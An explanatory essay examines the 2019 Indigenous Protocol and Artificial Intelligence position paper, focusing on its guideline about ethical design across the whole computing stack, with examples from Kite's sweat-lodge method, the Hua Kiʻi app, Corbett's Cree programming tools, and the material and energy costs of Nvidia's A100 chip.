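The position paper came from two workshops on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi, in 2019. In March, about thirty-five participants, most of them Indigenous people from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific, spent two days deciding what to discuss. From late May, a smaller group stayed for about a week to write and to build a prototype. Lewis edited the resulting collection of guidelines, essays, stories, poems and an account of an app. Like Lewis in his keynote, the working group rejects the idea of a single Indigenous perspective, and says that none of its members speaks for a whole community.

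One of its starting points was *Making Kin with the Machines*, a 2018 essay by Lewis, the historian Noelani Arista and the artists Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite. They drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas of kinship with animals, rocks and wind, and asked whether artificial intelligence could join those relationships, a question the workshops took up. These ideas of kinship also affect how to read the guidelines, because for someone who counts a mountain as a relative, mining it is an ethical matter even if no human suffers.

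The seven guidelines cover locality, relationships, responsibility to communities, governance, the cultural nature of computing, the extended stack, and Indigenous control of data. The working group marked them "v.1" and said their order is not a ranking. It expects each community to write its own version.

### The wording of guidelines 5 and 6

Guideline 5 starts from the principle that all technical systems are cultural and social systems. Designers should therefore know their own cultural assumptions, be wary of the biases that come with them, and find ways to accommodate other people's assumptions. Indigenous communities need to develop computing methods that suit their own practices, because so much of their communication now passes through computers.

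Guideline 6, "Apply Ethical Design to the Extended Stack", is four sentences long. The first makes culture the foundation of the stack. Engineers usually put the processor or the circuits at the bottom, so this is a claim that somebody's idea of what is worth building comes before any engineering. The next sentence requires an ethical evaluation to consider every component of the hardware and software, though it doesn't imply that every component is harmful. The guideline then extends the stack at both ends, from the extraction of materials and energy to their return to the earth. It ends by naming "do-no-harm" as the core ethic, but doesn't define harm or specify who should carry out the evaluation.

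Someone who rejects guideline 6's claim about culture can still accept the rest of it. Hardware ranked last among the layers for evidence of cultural bias, but even a chip with no cultural bias contains copper from a mine.

The position paper's introduction is more specific about culture. It argues that every layer of computing needs protocols, and that these often prescribe behaviour as well as describing how to communicate. They contain assumptions about what counts as data, which operations are worth doing, and what counts as a successful transaction.

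For example, when a website sends a recording over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, it also sends the code 200, meaning "OK". A catalogue that plays a "winter only" recording in July will send the same code, even though playing it then breaks the community's own protocol. HTTP also has a code for refusing a request, and in 2016 engineers published another for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons. A programmer could use the existing codes to refuse the recording until winter, provided that the catalogue had somewhere to store the rule.

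### How the guideline relates to the essay

Lewis's essay and guideline 6 both cover the whole stack, but the essay is about what computers can represent, while the guideline adds physical damage and a duty to look for it. The introduction's remarks on protocols are much closer to the essay than guideline 6 is.

The position paper's reading list includes the 2019 essay among the works that participants drew on in their workshop discussions. The guidelines have no notes, so there is no record of which sentence, if any, came from it. When Brown and colleagues reprinted the guidelines in 2023, they credited the sentence about culture and the stack to Lewis's 2016 essay "Preparations for a Haunting". Lewis was one of the three people who reprinted them, so the credit is probably reliable.

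Brown, Whaanga and Lewis criticise debates about ethical AI for treating the systems as separate from their materials and energy, and from the communities that supply them. They add that silicon, plastic, aluminium and yttrium should influence when people use AI systems and when they abstain. This goes further than asking for cleaner mines, because it includes the option of not using a system.

Lewis's own essay in the position paper is more speculative. He lists the layers from silicon up to whole systems, calls each "culturally inflected", and wonders what would change if the culture were Indigenous. His examples include an operating system by Cheyenne computer scientists and microchips made with the care of a Lakota community raising a sweat lodge.

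### Building a computer like a sweat lodge

Kite, a Lakota artist, works out the microchip idea in "How to Build Anything Ethically", another contribution to the position paper. She developed it with two relatives, Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis, and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. Kite sets the steps for building a computer beside the steps for building a sweat lodge, a small structure where people hold ceremonies around heated stones.

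Someone who wants to build a lodge first serves an apprenticeship, and there must be a need for the lodge. Likewise, the computer's builders would consult people who know about computing, ethics and mining, and establish why anyone needs the machine. Lodge builders offer tobacco when they collect the sixteen willows for the frame. For metals, Kite suggests starting with fair wages for the people involved and restoring the land to health. The builders would name the finished computer, introduce it to everyone it affects, and remain responsible for its repair and recycling.

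Kite's family teaches that stones have something like an inner life, and much of a computer begins as rock. She asks readers at what point they would start to respect the materials, though she isn't asking them to treat their computers as sacred.

The work stopped at a plan because, Kite says, some of her ideas are "not currently possible" and others would require investment in research or a radical change in how technology companies operate. Her standard for materials is especially hard to meet, since she wants research into devices that use no new material. But her eleven general questions, such as who receives compensation and how it affects them, are easy to reuse. Teaching material from the City University of New York has students write down these questions from a talk Kite gave in 2023 and then imagine their own protocol.

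### An app with a veneer of Hawaiian

Six participants in the second workshop built Hua Kiʻi, a phone app that names objects in Hawaiian. When the user photographs a backpack, for example, the app displays a Hawaiian word for it. The team included Māori, Crow, Northern Cheyenne and Aboriginal Australian members, with Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai as the Hawaiian language experts.

The app uses an image classifier, a model trained to recognise objects in pictures, to produce an English label. It then looks up that label in a table of Hawaiian words. The team compiled the table partly from an online dictionary, and Arista and Nāhuewai corrected the errors and filled the gaps. They could find no Hawaiian word for "ski", but they had several for "backpack", so they asked on social media and found that speakers on the eastern islands preferred different words from speakers on Oʻahu and Kauaʻi.

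They had much less control over the classifier. With one week and no large collection of suitable photographs, they couldn't train their own, so they used an existing one that recognised up to 90 kinds of object. They had considered a model with 1,000 labels, but it identified dogs only by breed. The smaller model could identify a fire hydrant but had no category for kalo (taro), the staple crop of traditional Hawaiian farming. The team said they had built an English app "with a veneer of Hawaiian".

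This is a clear case of the inheritance Lewis describes. The Hawaiian experts could choose the word for each category, but somebody else had already chosen the categories. The tutorial for a 2021 demonstration, *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, invites speakers of other languages to make their own version by replacing the Hawaiian words in one file. That is a generous way to share the work, but a Cree version would still have to start from the same list of objects.

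Communities can help fill in the missing data. In early 2025 Hawaiian speakers contributed recordings to Lauleo, which collects voices for speech-to-text tools "done by and for the community" (UH Hilo, 2025). Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian engineer who attended the first workshop, works on it with the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media. He told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (*Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data*, 2025) that control of data begins with Native Hawaiians creating AI for themselves from the ground up. Lauleo starts with the data, which is still several layers above the mines in guideline 6.

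### Programming in Cree

Jon Corbett, a Nehiyaw-Métis artist and programmer, began his work independently of the workshops. (Nehiyaw is the Plains Cree people's name for themselves.) In 2014 he tried to use Cree words, written in syllabics, as names in his programs, but the software displayed the characters as empty boxes. His article *ᐊᒐᐦᑭᐯᐦᐃᑲᓇ ᒫᒥᑐᓀᔨᐦᐃᒋᑲᓂᐦᑳᓂᕽ* (2023) describes the project that followed, Ancestral Code. The project consists of a keyboard for typing syllabics, a program for writing code, and a programming language with two forms. Cree# uses Latin letters and resembles the existing language C#, while âcimow uses syllabics and reads more like a story. The programmer inserts code into a transcribed story, and running the code produces moving images to accompany the story.

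An earlier program of Corbett's shows how culture can affect code. It drew portraits of his family as digital beadwork, at first placing each row of beads from left to right. This was simple and efficient, but when he beads by hand, one unbroken thread runs to the right along one row and back to the left along the next. He rewrote the program to follow the thread. Both versions could produce identical portraits, so a test of the output might not detect the change. The order matters to Corbett because the continuous thread has a meaning in Métis beadwork.

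Simon Fraser University's *Cree coding decolonizes computer programming* describes another example, a digital version of smudging, the burning of herbs to purify and protect. Before running a program, Corbett's software clears the memory and the screen so that leftover data can't affect the program. Programmers often clear memory for the same practical reason, but here the step also represents a ceremony that a Cree programmer may already know.

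Corbett got further down the software stack than the Hua Kiʻi team did. He designed a new font because he knew of only one evenly spaced font that deliberately included the syllabics. But in an interview with Simon Fraser University (2023), he spoke of what his Cree toolkit "would/will include", so it was still unfinished. The version he described was for Windows. The hardware part of his dissertation, *ᓀᐦᐃᔭᐤ ᒫᒥᑐᓀᔨᐦᒋᑲᓂᐦᑳᐣ ᐃᑖᑎᓯᐏᐣ*, concentrates on keyboard layout, and the operating system and processor beneath the keyboard are ordinary ones.

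### Abundant Intelligences

The workshops also led to a much larger research programme, according to the website of the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) set out its plans in *Abundant intelligences*. They repeat Lewis's earlier claim that the AI industry has an epistemology problem, and apply it to a well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. They object that this definition makes intelligence the property of a single agent and leaves out the relationships and culture that determine which actions make sense.

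The programme has four local groups, called Pods. The Hawaiian Pod plans to build software that draws on traditional knowledge and soil science to help people care for soil. Another, at Bard College in New York State, is studying how AI tools might work with a human dreamer. Each project is supposed to listen to a community first and only later "formalize" the community's knowledge so that machines can process it.

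As of 2024 the prototypes were planned but not built. Lewis and colleagues also acknowledged that the programme could fail because the gap between Indigenous knowledge and computing may be too wide to bridge. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show where the limits are. That seems right, provided the communities also get something useful from it.

The slogan about epistemology fits Lewis's essay better than it fits guideline 6. A better theory of knowledge won't clean a river that a mine has poisoned, and the mine's owners may have known exactly what they were doing.

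### One chip

None of these projects built a processor, so the guideline still needs a test at that end of the stack. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, is convenient because Sophia Falk and colleagues published two studies of it in 2025. *From FLOPs to Footprints* lists 32 elements in the hardware and reports that about 90 per cent of it consists of heavy metals. Copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel make up most of its mass. The chip draws up to 400 watts. At full power it would use about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a third of what an average American home uses.

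Taken literally, do-no-harm rules out this chip, because no company can currently mine, refine and discard those metals without damaging something. In his conversation with Kite, Stover gives a stricter and more exact rule, that people shouldn't take what they can't replace in a reasonable time. His rule would allow people to harvest willows, which grow back, but to use only recycled copper, since the ore doesn't. This is consistent with Kite's wish to use no new materials.

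Refusing to build also has drawbacks. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their programme may seem to conflict with calls to use fewer computers. They answer that if Indigenous people stay out, existing elites gain more power over the technology. If they are right, every option does some harm, and someone has to weigh the harms against each other.

Running the chip on average American electricity would cause about 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Moving it to Montréal, where Lewis works, would avoid most of those emissions, because Québec gets nearly all its electricity from hydroelectric dams. But the dams of the James Bay project flooded thousands of square kilometres of Cree hunting land, and mercury from the flooded soil built up in the fish. There is no common unit for comparing the emissions avoided with the loss of a family's hunting ground.

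It is also unclear who should judge. Guideline 3 makes systems that involve Indigenous communities accountable to those communities first, and guideline 7 gives them control of their data, but a chip affects people in many countries who will never meet. Members of the same people can also disagree. In 2002 the Cree of Québec approved an agreement that allowed the diversion of the Rupert River in return for a share of the revenue from their territory. Four years later, voters in three of the affected communities opposed the diversion.

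The best defense of guideline 6 is that it calls for an evaluation and lets communities set the thresholds. The wording mostly supports this, since it says that evaluators should "consider" every component. The working group also expected communities to adapt the guidelines. American environmental law has worked in a similar way since 1970. Federal agencies must study the consequences of a major project before approving it, but the law that requires the study doesn't forbid them to approve a harmful one. Under guideline 6, a company could likewise list every harm and carry on. To prevent that, a community would need the power to refuse, which the guideline doesn't provide.

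Even so, the evaluation can change what people do. In another study, *More than Carbon*, Falk and colleagues assessed the A100 chips used to train the language model BLOOM. Running the chips accounted for 96 per cent of the climate impact, but manufacturing them accounted for 99 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity and 85 per cent of the depletion of minerals and metals. Someone who looked only at the electricity would recommend cleaner power, which would do almost nothing to reduce the toxicity. Keeping each chip for three years instead of one would cut the number of new chips needed by two-thirds.
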